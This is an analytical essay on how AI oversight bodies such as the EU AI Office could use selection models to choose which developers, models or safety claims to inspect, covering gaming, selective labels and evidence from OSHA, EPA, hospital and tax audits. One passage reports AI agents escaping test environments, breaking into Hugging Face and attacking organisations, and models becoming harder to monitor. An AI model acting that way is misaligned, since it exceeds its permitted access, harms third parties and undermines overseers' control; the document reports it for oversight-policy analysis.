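# Using models to choose which AI developers to inspect: gaming, disclosure and fair process

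## Which AI developers can be inspected, and how they are chosen now

An AI oversight body is a public authority with legal power to examine companies that develop artificial intelligence. The leading example is the AI Office, a department of the European Commission that has enforced the European Union's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can, for example, demand information in writing or test a model directly. Such an examination is an inspection if the company has no right to refuse it.

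Inspectors are scarce, and developers produce models and safety documents faster than anyone can check them, so an oversight body has to choose which developers to inspect. Tax authorities, bank supervisors and workplace inspectorates mostly use risk-based inspection rather than choosing at random or waiting for an accident. They estimate which firms are most likely to be breaking the rules and how much harm a breach would do, then inspect the firms that rank highest.

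The estimate can come from an official's judgment, a points table, or a selection model, which is a statistical, machine-learning or language model that ranks the candidates for inspection. The selection model uses whatever the authority knows about each candidate. For an AI developer, that might include the computing power behind its latest model, its past incidents, complaints from staff or customers, and the text of its safety reports. Usually the authority also supplies the recorded results of earlier inspections, known as labels, and the selection model learns which features were associated with a breach. It then gives each candidate a number, the risk score, and the authority works down the ranking until its inspectors run out of time. The features, their weights and any cut-offs make up the targeting criteria. A candidate can be a firm, a single model, or a single claim in a safety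 report, such as a developer's statement that its model cannot help a novice make a pathogen.

Gaming means lowering one's risk score without lowering the risk behind it. If the score counts reported incidents, a developer can lower it by having fewer incidents or by reporting fewer of them, and the under-reporting is gaming. Keeping the criteria secret makes gaming harder, but it can also make the choice of whom to inspect less legitimate, in the sense that firms and the public have less reason to accept it. They need grounds to believe that officials followed a safety-related rule and didn't pick any firm out of spite or spare one as a favour.

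### The powers of the EU AI Office

Under the AI Act, every provider of a general-purpose AI model, meaning one that can perform many different tasks, must keep documentation, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and secure the model against attack. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists chemical and biological incidents, cyber offence and loss of control among these harms. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and some developers may have reasons to stay below that threshold.

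Christoph (2026) describes the office's escalating powers in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under Article 91, the office can demand technical documentation, training-data summaries and other compliance records. If this information is insufficient, or if the Act's Scientific Panel of independent experts sends a formal alert about a systemic risk, Article 92 lets the office test the model itself or appoint outside experts to test it. Under Article 93, it can require a provider to correct a breach, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the law-firm publication WSGR Data Advisor. Christoph puts 3% of turnover at more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

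In July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how deep a test can go. The office can ask for the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. It can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators do. A developer that cannot watch the test will find it harder to game the next one by preparing a model for it. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it finds at first sight that there has been a breach. The regulation also sets out the developer's rights of defence.

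Two limits narrow the list of candidate models. The first applies temporarily to models that were on the market before 2 August 2025, whose providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor. The second is that the Act's definition excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release, and most duties begin when a provider places a model on the market. A Chinese legal analysis, Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), treats this second limit as a structural gap in the Act.

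This gap became a practical problem in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its model Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Both incidents began in test environments. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that people familiar with the Commission's thinking believe the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment, while outside lawyers doubt that the Act covers such incidents. If the lawyers are right, a selection model could rank an internal test as the greatest danger in the industry, and the AI Office might lack the authority to inspect it.

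### State laws and federal bills in the United States

American law relies much more on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and puts its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi (2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. California officials cannot demand a model's weights and test it, as European officials can. They choose which claims and incident reports to examine, and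 Ziosi lists how to triage the reports among the design questions still to be settled.

New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. New York's law, the RAISE Act, places an oversight office inside the state's Department of Financial Services and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Huxiu notes that the Illinois act is triggered by development as well as release, and that the state laws cover training indirectly, through risk assessments of internal use and annual third-party audits. When every covered firm must be audited each year, no one has to choose which firms to audit, but the auditor still has to decide what to examine.

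Members of Congress have proposed bills, but none has become law. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a safety bill within a week. On 24 September, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that the act would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce, with civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

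### How the AI Office chose its first recipients

The AI Office is therefore where we can see how an AI oversight body chooses developers under compulsory powers. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after those powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers before the office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the document was titled "Simple request for information" and that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their extra duties.

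Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, gave the best account of which companies received which questions in an interview two days later for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Safety questions went to some makers of the most advanced models but not all, Virkkunen explained, because the Commission had already been in very close dialogue with certain providers over the preceding months. These questions covered how developers protect the model against theft, what access they give to outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The office used a clearer criterion for copyright questions, which it sent to more than 30 companies that had not published the training-data form or had not answered its informal enquiries.

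That interview is also the strongest source for the often-repeated figure of 30. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026), a news-agency report, says that the Commission confirmed requests to more than 30 AI firms and that Virkkunen later named OpenAI, Anthropic and several unnamed Chinese companies among the recipients. But that figure refers to the copyright exercise. The number of developers that had to answer questions about safety is not public and is probably much smaller.

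A further round of requests followed the agent incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). Stanciuc dates the formal requests about the breaches to October. In November the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they affected the EU, and what each company had since changed in its risk assessment and security (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies, and Stanciuc reported that formal proceedings could open that month or in January.

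So the office used at least four grounds for choosing: how capable a developer's models are, how much the developer had already talked to the office, whether paperwork was missing, and whether something had gone wrong. The Commission had already set out a fifth in its guidelines, which is whether a developer has signed its voluntary Code of Practice. As Christoph points out, the Commission promises there to trust signatories more and to send more information requests to developers that do not sign. Meta is the best-known company that has not signed.

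These are targeting criteria, though nobody computed a score, and developers can game some of them. A developer can avoid being grouped with those that published no training-data form by publishing one with little detail. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' disclosures were sketchy or absent. Friendly conversation with officials may reflect openness or may be an easy way to delay a binding request, and outsiders can't easily tell which. OpenAI and Anthropic show that cooperation does not protect a developer once an incident is in the news. The record on legitimacy is mixed. Virkkunen gave reasons in public within days. A developer that got the copyright letter could work out why, but one that got the safety questions when a competitor did not would have to accept "dialogue" as the explanation on trust.

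Choosing developers to inspect on the basis of incidents has a different weakness. Before enforcement began, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit, argued that the office should concentrate on the few providers of the most capable models and not wait for a major incident. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports that Touzet also warned against neglecting biological risks merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred. This seems right, because incidents reveal the failures that somebody notices, and cyber break-ins have victims who notice them.

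None of this required a selection model, and as of early December 2026 no public document or news report shows any AI oversight body using one. So evidence about how such a model would perform has to come from other fields, mainly tax, finance and workplace safety.

The AI Office has several channels for tips. Anyone can use its complaint tool to report AI systems that the office supervises. People who work with AI providers can report violations securely through a whistleblower tool, and companies that build products on someone else's model have their own channel. The 60 experts on the Scientific Panel can also alert the office to systemic risks. The European Commission's *AI scientific panel* records a special meeting on 9 October 2026 about loss-of-control incidents. These tips are natural inputs to a selection model, but they are uneven, since a company with many staff and business customers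 has more people in a position to complain about it.

The AI Office has few staff to read all this. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gives a total of 71 for those two units and says about 40 more posts are expected during 2027. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher figure for the safety unit, over 40, in a parliamentary reply reported in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 staff on general-purpose models by 2030.

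### The small-population problem

An AI oversight body has only a few dozen companies to choose from, compared with the millions of returns a tax authority can audit, and perhaps five or ten of those companies build frontier models. Having so few candidates limits what a selection model can do.

Suppose the regulator oversees 30 developers and has enough staff for six inspections a year, and that six of the 30 are breaking a rule in a way an inspection would uncover. If the regulator chooses six developers at random, each has a one-in-five chance of being inspected in any year, and the regulator will find 6 × 6/30 = 1.2 offenders on average. With perfect foresight, it would find all six. A useful selection model would find somewhere between 1.2 and six on average.

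Learning which developers to inspect would be slow, because random inspections would give the model only about one example of a breach per year. Checking whether the model beats a lottery would take nearly as long. Suppose that in its first year it picks six developers and two are in breach. Its hit rate (the share of inspections that find a breach) is 33%, against an average of 20% for a lottery. Luck could easily explain that difference, since the 95% confidence interval for two out of six runs from about 4% to 78%. The regulator would need about eight years at the same rate, or 16 breaches in 48 inspections, before the bottom of the interval rose above 20%. By then the developers would have replaced every AI model that the early inspections examined.

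One solution is to rank individual models or safety claims instead of developers. If each of the 30 developers has three models in service and makes ten checkable safety claims about each, the regulator has 90 models or 900 claims to rank, and one visit can test several claims. This is also closer to the choice regulators face with the largest laboratories. They don't need a predictive model to know that OpenAI and Anthropic deserve attention, but they do need to decide whether to inspect the newest model, an older one with more users, a particular deployment, or the containment of an internal test. A high score for OpenAI as a company would not have sent inspectors to the test environment from which its agents reached Hugging Face.

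There is some political demand for checking individual claims. Uuk describes an open letter, supported by the computer scientist Stuart Russell among others, that asks EU leaders to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about computing power and evaluation results, because the most demanding duties under the Act depend on what providers declare about themselves. However, counting claims rather than developers makes the sample look more informative than it is. Claims from one company come from the same staff, with the same habits and often the same test software, so 900 claims from 30 developers carry much less information than 900 claims from 900 developers would.

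The other option is to station evaluators permanently inside all the top firms instead of choosing among them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every operating commercial nuclear power plant, and limits how long each may stay at one site so that they do not grow too close to the operator. Staffing this would be manageable for a handful of AI laboratories. Two evaluators at each of six laboratories would be 12 people, about a third of the AI Office's safety team, but two at each of 30 developers would be 60, most of the staff of both enforcement units.

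Resident evaluators would see internal tests as they happen, and a laboratory could not prepare for them as it could for an occasional visit. They would need a stronger legal basis than the EU has now, because the Commission's regulation ties access to the aims of a particular evaluation and creates no permanent post. They might also come to share the laboratory's point of view. They would still have to choose which of several hundred experiments to examine each day, and the laboratory's staff would be well placed to learn what they tend to choose. It might be sensible to put residents in the few laboratories at the frontier, where a selection model could help them choose among experiments and claims, and to rank whole firms only among the two dozen or so other developers.

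## Choosing what the model should predict and what data it learns from

Whether an oversight body ranks developers, AI models or individual safety claims, someone has to decide what the risk score estimates. The score could estimate the chance that an inspection would find a breach, the harm expected if nobody inspects, or the harm an inspection would prevent. This choice can change which companies are inspected.

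Suppose a regulator has time to inspect one of three developers. A small firm has probably failed to publish its training-data summary, which harms almost no one. A frontier laboratory may have a serious security weakness, but it has already told the regulator and its engineers are working on a fix, so an inspection would speed up the repair only slightly. A mid-sized developer may never have properly tested whether its model helps people make biological weapons, and would probably start if inspectors asked. The numbers below are invented, and the units of harm are arbitrary.

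| Developer | Chance of a breach | Harm if there is a breach | Expected harm | Share an inspection would prevent | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firm | 80% | 5 | 4 | 50% | 2 |
| Frontier laboratory | 30% | 100 | 30 | 10% | 3 |
| Mid-sized developer | 20% | 50 | 10 | 60% | 6 |

A model selects the small firm if it predicts breaches, the frontier laboratory if it predicts harm, and the mid-sized developer if it predicts the effect of an inspection.

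If the regulator wants to reduce harm, it should in principle rank developers by how much harm an inspection would prevent. But harm prevented is the hardest outcome to estimate, because it depends on what would have happened without the inspection. A developer that ignores everything inspectors tell it would also score low, so inspectors would rarely visit it. A regulator that ranks this way needs another way to deal with stubborn developers, such as fines. The measure also leaves out deterrence, because inspecting the frontier laboratory might make its competitors more careful even if it changed little at the laboratory itself.

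### Predicting breaches or predicting harm

The usual definition of risk already includes harm. The OECD's *Data-Driven, Information-Enabled Regulatory Delivery* (2021) defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm, its scope (such as the number of people affected) and its degree. The OECD also says that the size of the harm is currently difficult to predict, which may be why so many selection models predict breaches instead.

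*The Distributive Effects of Risk Prediction in Environmental Compliance* (Benami, Whitaker and colleagues, 2021), a Stanford-led study, measured the loss from this substitution using data from the Clean Water Act, the main US law against water pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted to halve the share of facilities in "significant noncompliance" and had asked academic groups to help with machine learning. The team trained two random forests, a type of model that averages many decision trees, on the same 27 features of about 40,000 discharge permits. The breach model predicted whether a facility would exceed its limits badly enough to count as significantly noncompliant. The pollution model predicted how far the facility would exceed its limits, adding up the percentage over the limit for each pollutant and counting toxic ones double.

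Only about half of the models' picks were the same. Of the breach model's picks, 97% were in significant noncompliance, against 87% of the pollution model's. But the pollution model's picks were much further over their limits, averaging 210 on the researchers' measure against 116. The breach model therefore looks better if the EPA counts violators and much worse if it counts pollution, because violations vary greatly in size. Among the violators with individual permits for nitrogen, the half closest to the limit accounted for 1.8% of the total excess, and a single facility accounted for 40%.

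The choice also changed which communities inspectors would visit. The breach model favoured facilities in rural areas, with around 400 people per square mile nearby, while the pollution model's picks averaged nearly 700. The average minority share was 16.7% around the breach model's picks and 19% around the pollution model's. Nobody at the EPA had set out to favour rural or white areas. Benami said in Stanford HAI's *Assessing Regulatory Fairness Through Machine Learning* (2021) that building the models "forced a conversation about making implicit decisions explicit". I think that is the best argument for writing down a target, even if the regulator never uses the model.

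The earlier decision about which facilities to cover also mattered. The EPA's initiative included only facilities with individual permits and left out those with general permits, which each cover many similar dischargers. States decide which kind to issue, and 42% of sewage-treatment plants had general permits. Benami and colleagues found that plants with the two kinds of permit had broadly similar discharge limits, and that facilities with general permits tended to be in denser places with larger minority populations than the average facility in the initiative. A model can't rank facilities that aren't on its list, and the AI Act's exclusion of models still in development could leave a similar gap in an AI oversight body's list.

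The harm from AI breaches is probably even more unequal than the harm from nitrogen. If most past breaches were missing forms, a model trained on them would become good at finding missing forms. There are too few serious AI incidents to learn severity from data, so officials would have to assign it by hand, perhaps giving one point to a late summary, 20 to an unreported security failure and 100 to a dangerous capability that the developer never tested. These weights are crude, but people can debate them, whereas a model that only predicts whether a breach will occur treats all breaches as equally serious without anyone having defended that choice.

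### Predicting what an inspection would prevent

The best evidence on targeting inspections where they would have the most effect comes from workplace safety. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1% of the workplaces they oversee. Under its Site-Specific Targeting programme, which ran from 1999 to 2014, OSHA surveyed 60,000 to 80,000 workplaces a year about their injuries. It put the roughly 3,500 with the highest injury rates on a primary list and the next 7,000 on a secondary list. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, it entered the number it could manage, and OSHA's software picked that many at random.

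*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) used the lottery to compare workplaces that differed only by chance. Its sample included 16,141 cases from the 2001 to 2010 lists, of which the software had drawn 6,977. An inspection reduced serious injuries, those that cause days away from work, by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years.

That figure is less certain than it looks. In the appendix, Johnson and colleagues report that being drawn for inspection cut serious injuries by about 3.5%, with a standard error of 1.7 points. The 95% interval therefore runs from just above zero to nearly 7%. The effect of an actual inspection is larger because OSHA never inspected some of the workplaces that the software drew, and later inspected more than a quarter of those that the software had not drawn.

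The researchers then estimated what other rules would have achieved with the same number of inspections. To predict injuries, they used Super Learner, which combines the predictions of several algorithms. To predict the effect of an inspection, they used a causal forest, which groups similar workplaces and compares injuries at those the lottery picked with injuries at those it didn't. The inputs included past injuries, size, industry, region, complaints and earlier inspections. The researchers trained the models on half of the sample, tested them on the other half, and repeated this with 250 different splits.

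According to a passage quoted in the Conversable Economist blog post *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), inspecting the workplaces with the most injuries over the previous four years would have prevented 1.9 times as many injuries as OSHA's programme did. Inspecting the workplaces with the most predicted injuries would have prevented 2.1 times as many, and inspecting those where an inspection was predicted to prevent the most injuries would have prevented 2.2 times as many. The best of these rules would have been worth up to $850 million over the decade.

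A rule that anyone could apply with a spreadsheet achieves three-quarters of the gain (0.9 out of 1.2). Conversable Economist attributes this to noise in a single year's figures. OSHA ranked workplaces by their injury rate two years earlier, so a workplace with one freak accident in 20 years could reach the top of the list just after fixing the cause. Part of the gain may also come from workplace size, because OSHA ranked by injuries per worker, while the models predicted the number of injuries, which is higher at large workplaces.

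It is less clear that predicting the effect of inspection works better than predicting harm. When Johnson and colleagues trained both models only on the lists up to 2006 and applied them to later ones, as OSHA would have had to do, the order reversed. Assigning a workplace to inspection prevented about 0.97 serious injuries a year under the rule based on predicted injuries and 0.66 under the rule based on predicted effect. Each estimate has an error of about 0.3, so the two rules performed about equally well. This would make sense if inspections cut injuries by a similar percentage everywhere, because inspectors would then prevent the most injuries where the most occur.

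An AI oversight body cannot copy the method, because it would have too little data. The study covered thousands of workplaces, which averaged between four and five serious injuries a year each. A developer may go years without a serious incident, and six inspections a year would never provide enough data to train a causal forest. But the finding that expected harm works about as well as harm prevented is useful to anyone who cannot estimate harm prevented. Officials could rank developers by expected harm, then move one down if an inspection would plainly add nothing, as with the frontier laboratory in the table. They could also record what each developer changed after each inspection, so that in ten years they have data to learn from.

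The advantage of four years of records over one also matters here. The AI Office's autumn 2026 requests to OpenAI and Anthropic followed incidents in a single summer. A regulator has to investigate such incidents, but a mediocre record over several model releases may predict a developer's next failure better than one dramatic incident does.

### Firms that nobody has inspected

OSHA's lottery also avoids a problem in most inspection records. An authority usually learns whether a firm was in breach only by inspecting it, and it rarely picks firms at random. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *OSHA Inspections Low Cost RCT Summary* (2014) explains that many OSHA inspections follow an accident or a complaint, so inspected workplaces may differ from others in ways that no dataset records. Comparing the two groups can therefore give badly wrong results even after statistical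 adjustment.

Suppose a regulator oversees 30 developers. Half have had a public incident, and each half contains three rule-breakers. The regulator inspects only the developers with incidents and finds that a fifth of them are in breach, but it has no inspection results for the rest. If an analyst then labels every uninspected developer as compliant, the model will learn that developers without incidents never break the rules. It will keep directing inspections to the same half, and the new results will seem to confirm its predictions, so collecting more data this way won't correct the error.

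Random inspections help because they give every developer a known chance of being inspected. If developers without incidents have a one-in-ten chance, the analyst can count each one inspected as ten. In general, each inspected developer gets a weight of 1/*p*, where *p* is its chance of inspection. If *p* is zero, no weight works, so a regulator that never inspects a group cannot correct for the omission afterwards.

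This also limits the OSHA study. The software randomly selected workplaces only from a list of those with high injury rates, so the models could not learn how inspections affect workplaces that report few injuries.

With six inspections a year, choosing the developer for one of them at random would produce one unbiased result a year, which is far too little to train a model. (A later section covers how many to choose this way.) Randomising within a visit would take fewer resources. During each visit, inspectors could check the five safety claims with the highest risk scores and two more chosen at random. They would learn fairly quickly whether the scores pick out false claims, but they would learn nothing about developers they never visit.

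Another way to avoid selective labels is to predict something that every firm reports. OSHA's injury figures came from a survey and the EPA's discharge figures mostly from monthly reports, so both agencies had results for firms they had not inspected. But the firm then controls the label. Of the 11,155 facilities with general permits that Benami and colleagues counted as significantly noncompliant, 10,110 were counted because they had not sent in their reports, and a facility that sends no reports is never recorded as exceeding its limits.

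#### Models that need no labels

Unlike a supervised model, anomaly detection needs no labels. It looks for candidates that differ from what their circumstances would predict. *Risk-based regulation for all* (Ribas and Bermudez, 2022) presents a simple version designed for Brazil's telecommunications regulator, using consumer complaints. The method estimates each municipality's expected complaint rate from the rates in the municipalities that influence it, then divides the actual rate by the expected one. A town with two complaints per million customers where one was expected scores 2, while a town with 101 where 100 were expected scores 1.01. The second town's problem is probably regional, in which case a local inspection would not find the cause.

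An AI oversight body has complaints but no inspection history, so it could start on this kind of analysis immediately. It might compare each developer's reported incidents with the number expected given its users and type of product. A ratio far below one would deserve as much attention as one far above it, because it could mean the developer isn't looking for incidents or isn't reporting them.

The drawback is that an unusual developer may not be unsafe, and without labels nobody can tell how often the two coincide. With only five or ten frontier developers, each is unusual in some respect. Comparing a developer with its own past may work better. If a developer tested whether its last three models could help with cyberattacks, and its report on the fourth does not mention such a test, an official can ask why.

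The OECD warns that machine learning finds the greatest risk of non-compliance but does not always help with the "unknowns". Anomaly detection can find some of these, and random inspection can find those that leave no trace in the data. Ribas and Bermudez write that there is a consensus against random inspection. That view may be fair for a regulator that would choose all its inspections at random, but it leaves out what a regulator can learn from a few random ones.

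### The available data and who writes them

The developer itself writes most of what an AI oversight body could feed into a selection model.

| Data | Who writes them | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | The developer, unless a victim or journalist gets there first | Failures that nobody noticed or that staff decided not to report |
| Safety frameworks (a developer's rules for managing severe risks) | The developer | Whether staff follow the rules |
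| System cards (reports on a model's tests and risks, published at release) | The developer | Unflattering tests, and models that only staff use |
| Evaluations | The developer, or outside testers with whatever access they get | Abilities that the test failed to bring out |
| Complaints | Users, business customers and competitors | Harms that users cannot see |
| Whistleblower reports | Current and former staff | Problems at small firms, or where staff fear reprisals |

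OSHA had the same problem. A University of Pennsylvania researcher, writing in the Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies*, complains that using self-reported injury rates to choose targets sends inspectors to many "sheep in wolves' clothing", firms that obey the rules and report honestly. It misses violators whose injury rates look low because their records are wrong.

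OSHA had some defences. Johnson and colleagues describe how it compared a random sample of survey answers with the injury logs that employers must keep, and imposed large fines for inaccuracies. Each year it also put some workplaces on the target list because they had not answered or had reported suspiciously few injuries. An AI oversight body could similarly demand internal incident logs from a few randomly chosen developers and check them against what those developers had reported.

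Using many indicators, some of them from outsiders, may not make up for the faults of each. In 2013 England's hospital inspectorate, the Care Quality Commission, began using a tool called Intelligent Monitoring. It gave each hospital trust (an organisation that runs one or more hospitals) a score of 0, 1 or 2 on about 150 indicators, including death rates, waiting times, patient surveys and whistleblower reports. It added up the scores without weighting them and divided the total by the worst possible score. A whistleblowing indicator could therefore contribute no more than the one for staff flu vaccination.

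Griffiths, Beaussier and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Monitoring*, compared the scores with the ratings that large teams of inspectors gave after 103 visits. Inspectors gave poor ratings after 39 of the 50 visits to trusts in the Commission's top three risk bands (78%), and after 43 of the 53 visits to trusts classed as low-risk (81%). The tool was right 48% of the time, whereas predicting a poor rating for every trust would have been right 80% of the time.

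It did somewhat better at finding the very worst trusts. The 27 visits in the highest-risk band produced six of the 13 "Inadequate" ratings, while 27 visits chosen at random would have produced 3.4 on average. Finding nearly twice as many would help a short-staffed inspectorate. But this was the most favourable of several cut-offs the researchers tried, and the result still fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.08).

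Griffiths and colleagues could not say why the tool failed. Weighting the indicators equally may have obscured the useful ones. Most of the data described whole trusts, while poor care can be confined to one department. The inspectors' ratings may themselves be unreliable, or inspectors and indicators may measure different things. Selective labels could also have biased the result in either direction, since the Commission may have used private information to decide which trusts to visit first. The researchers suggest using machine learning to look for better weights and, if that fails, inspecting every trust in turn or choosing at random. The Commission might not be free to do either, because the law requires it to target inspections by risk, according to *Wisdom of patients*, a later article on using patient feedback for that purpose.

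A frontier AI developer resembles a hospital trust more than a factory. Its work is complex, inspectors have to use judgment to decide whether it is safe, and a dangerous lapse may be confined to one team. I therefore expect a score built from company-level indicators to perform more like the hospital tool than the OSHA models. Ranking claims or individual AI models instead of companies avoids some of these problems, because the data then describe what inspectors will examine.

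### Language models as readers of safety documents

Most of a developer's evidence is prose, so language models are an obvious way to turn it into scores. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether these models can judge compliance with the AI Act. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional systems, such as software for credit scoring or exam supervision, and steered two-thirds of them towards a breach. Three people with legal training rated each excerpt from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely). Ten leading language models of 2025 did the same with similar instructions.

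Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gave ratings within one point of the median expert's on 113 of the 120 excerpts. Other models were too lenient. OpenAI's o3 mini, for example, rated 54% of excerpts higher than the experts did and 2% lower. Leniency would matter a great deal if the regulator inspected only documents below a fixed score. It matters less if the regulator chooses by rank, because adding a point to every document's score doesn't change their order. o3 mini's ranking had a correlation of 0.80 with the experts', compared with 0.86 for Gemini. Telling another model, GPT-4o, to be harsh made it less lenient but reduced its agreement with the experts on every other measure.

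The newest models are probably better at reading documents, but this benchmark may not be able to show it, because the experts disagreed. Their agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which Marino and colleagues consider too low for strong conclusions. One expert was systematically harsh and another generous, and removing both experts' scores raises the figure to 0.786. One excerpt about credit scoring received a 1 and two 5s. When a language model's score for such a document differs from a lawyer's, it is hard to tell which is wrong.

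A more serious limitation is that the fictional documents describe the violations the model is meant to find. The researchers instructed the generator to describe a system that breaks a particular article, so a careful reader who knows the law can find the problem in the text. A real developer has a strong incentive to leave it out. An inspector needs to know whether the document is true, and even a skilled reader can't tell that from the text alone. Marino and colleagues also warn that developers could write their documentation to get a favourable assessment from the model. Their test covers the Act's "high-risk" systems, such as hiring software, rather than the general-purpose models that the AI Office supervises. *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026) provides another open dataset, but its worked example is the easier task of sorting systems into the Act's risk levels.

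Companies can already use automated checkers to assess themselves, but the results are poor. Tao, Kahraman and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers*, examined 12 of them. Most were questionnaires, and only two used AI. They ran six invented cases through eight of the questionnaires and read the 48 resulting reports. Many gave a risk label without establishing the company's role or exactly what system it was describing. Coverage of the law was weakest on governance and security duties, such as data governance, robustness and cybersecurity, the duties a safety inspector would care about most. Tao and colleagues conclude that the tools are suitable only for early orientation and may create a false sense of compliance. An oversight body should give a developer very little credit for passing one.

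It is safer to use a language model to extract facts and leave legal judgments, on which lawyers might disagree, to people. The model could record whether a system card reports a test for biological risk, who ran the test, how much access they had, and whether the previous card included the same test. An official can check each answer against the page in a minute, and the answers can become features in the selection model. However, the answers still depend on what the developer chose to write.

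### How little one good year proves

Suppose the oversight body has chosen a target and collected its data, and the first six inspections guided by the selection model find three developers in breach. In the earlier example of 30 developers, a lottery found 1.2 of the six offenders on average, so the model appears two and a half times as good.

But a random draw could also find at least three of the six offenders by luck. There are 593,775 ways to choose six developers from 30. There are 20 ways to choose three of the six offenders and 2,024 ways to choose three of the other 24 developers, so 40,480 of the possible draws (20 times 2,024) include exactly three offenders. Adding the draws with four, five or six offenders brings the total to 44,765, or 7.5% of all possible draws. So a regulator that chose at random would do at least this well about once in 13 years.

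A worthless model is more likely to appear successful if the regulator tries several models and reports on the best. If five worthless models each chose six developers independently, and each had a 7.5% chance of finding three or more offenders, the probability that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.925⁵, or about 32%. A good model can also do badly in a given year by chance. If each of its six picks had an even chance of being in breach, it would still find at most one offender about 11% of the time.

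The hit rate also favours one of the three targets, finding breaches. In the table of invented developers, a regulator that wanted to raise its hit rate would always inspect the small firm with the missing summary. A model designed to prevent harm should have a lower hit rate than one designed to find breaches, so the regulator has to weight each finding by its seriousness before comparing the two models. Weighting makes the results even noisier, because one or two inspections may then account for most of the total.

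## Checking that a model beats human selection: evidence from tax audits

An AI oversight body that carries out six inspections a year would take a long time to learn whether its selection model works. Tax authorities can find out much sooner because they audit many thousands of taxpayers and can measure each result by the extra tax owed. They also start with "extremely rich administrative data", according to IGC's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026), a paper from an economics research centre.

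Some tax authorities also audit a random sample of taxpayers, which largely solves the selective labels problem. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) does this through its National Research Program, in which examiners check returns almost line by line. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports that the programme supplied only about 2% of the audits of 2014 tax returns, but the study could still draw on nearly 72,000 random audits.

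The claim that a model beats human selection can mean that its audits find a breach more often, that they bring in more money, or that the people it selects pay more of their tax in later years. As with water pollution, a model can do well on the first measure and badly on the second.

### The American scoring formula and its successors

The IRS has ranked individual tax returns by computer since 1969. Its formula, DIF, gives higher scores to returns that look more promising to audit. The IRS keeps the formula secret and bases it on random audits from the National Research Program. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022) describes the IRS's selection algorithm as historically a classifier of misreporting, meaning that it predicted whether a taxpayer had misreported rather than how much tax was unpaid.

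The best public account of what came next is *The IRS Could Leverage Examination Results in Artificial Intelligence Examination Case Selection* (2025), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the IRS's official watchdog. TIGTA examined four newer models, none of which is trained on past audits. Each uses a form of anomaly detection to find returns that are unusual compared with others from the same year.

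The first model replaced a manual step in which employees called classifiers read the returns with high DIF scores and decided which items, if any, to examine. IRS managers told TIGTA that classifiers given the same returns reached different results. The model estimates what each completed line of a return should contain, compares that with what the taxpayer wrote, and passes the three most suspicious issues to an examiner, who can ignore them or add others.

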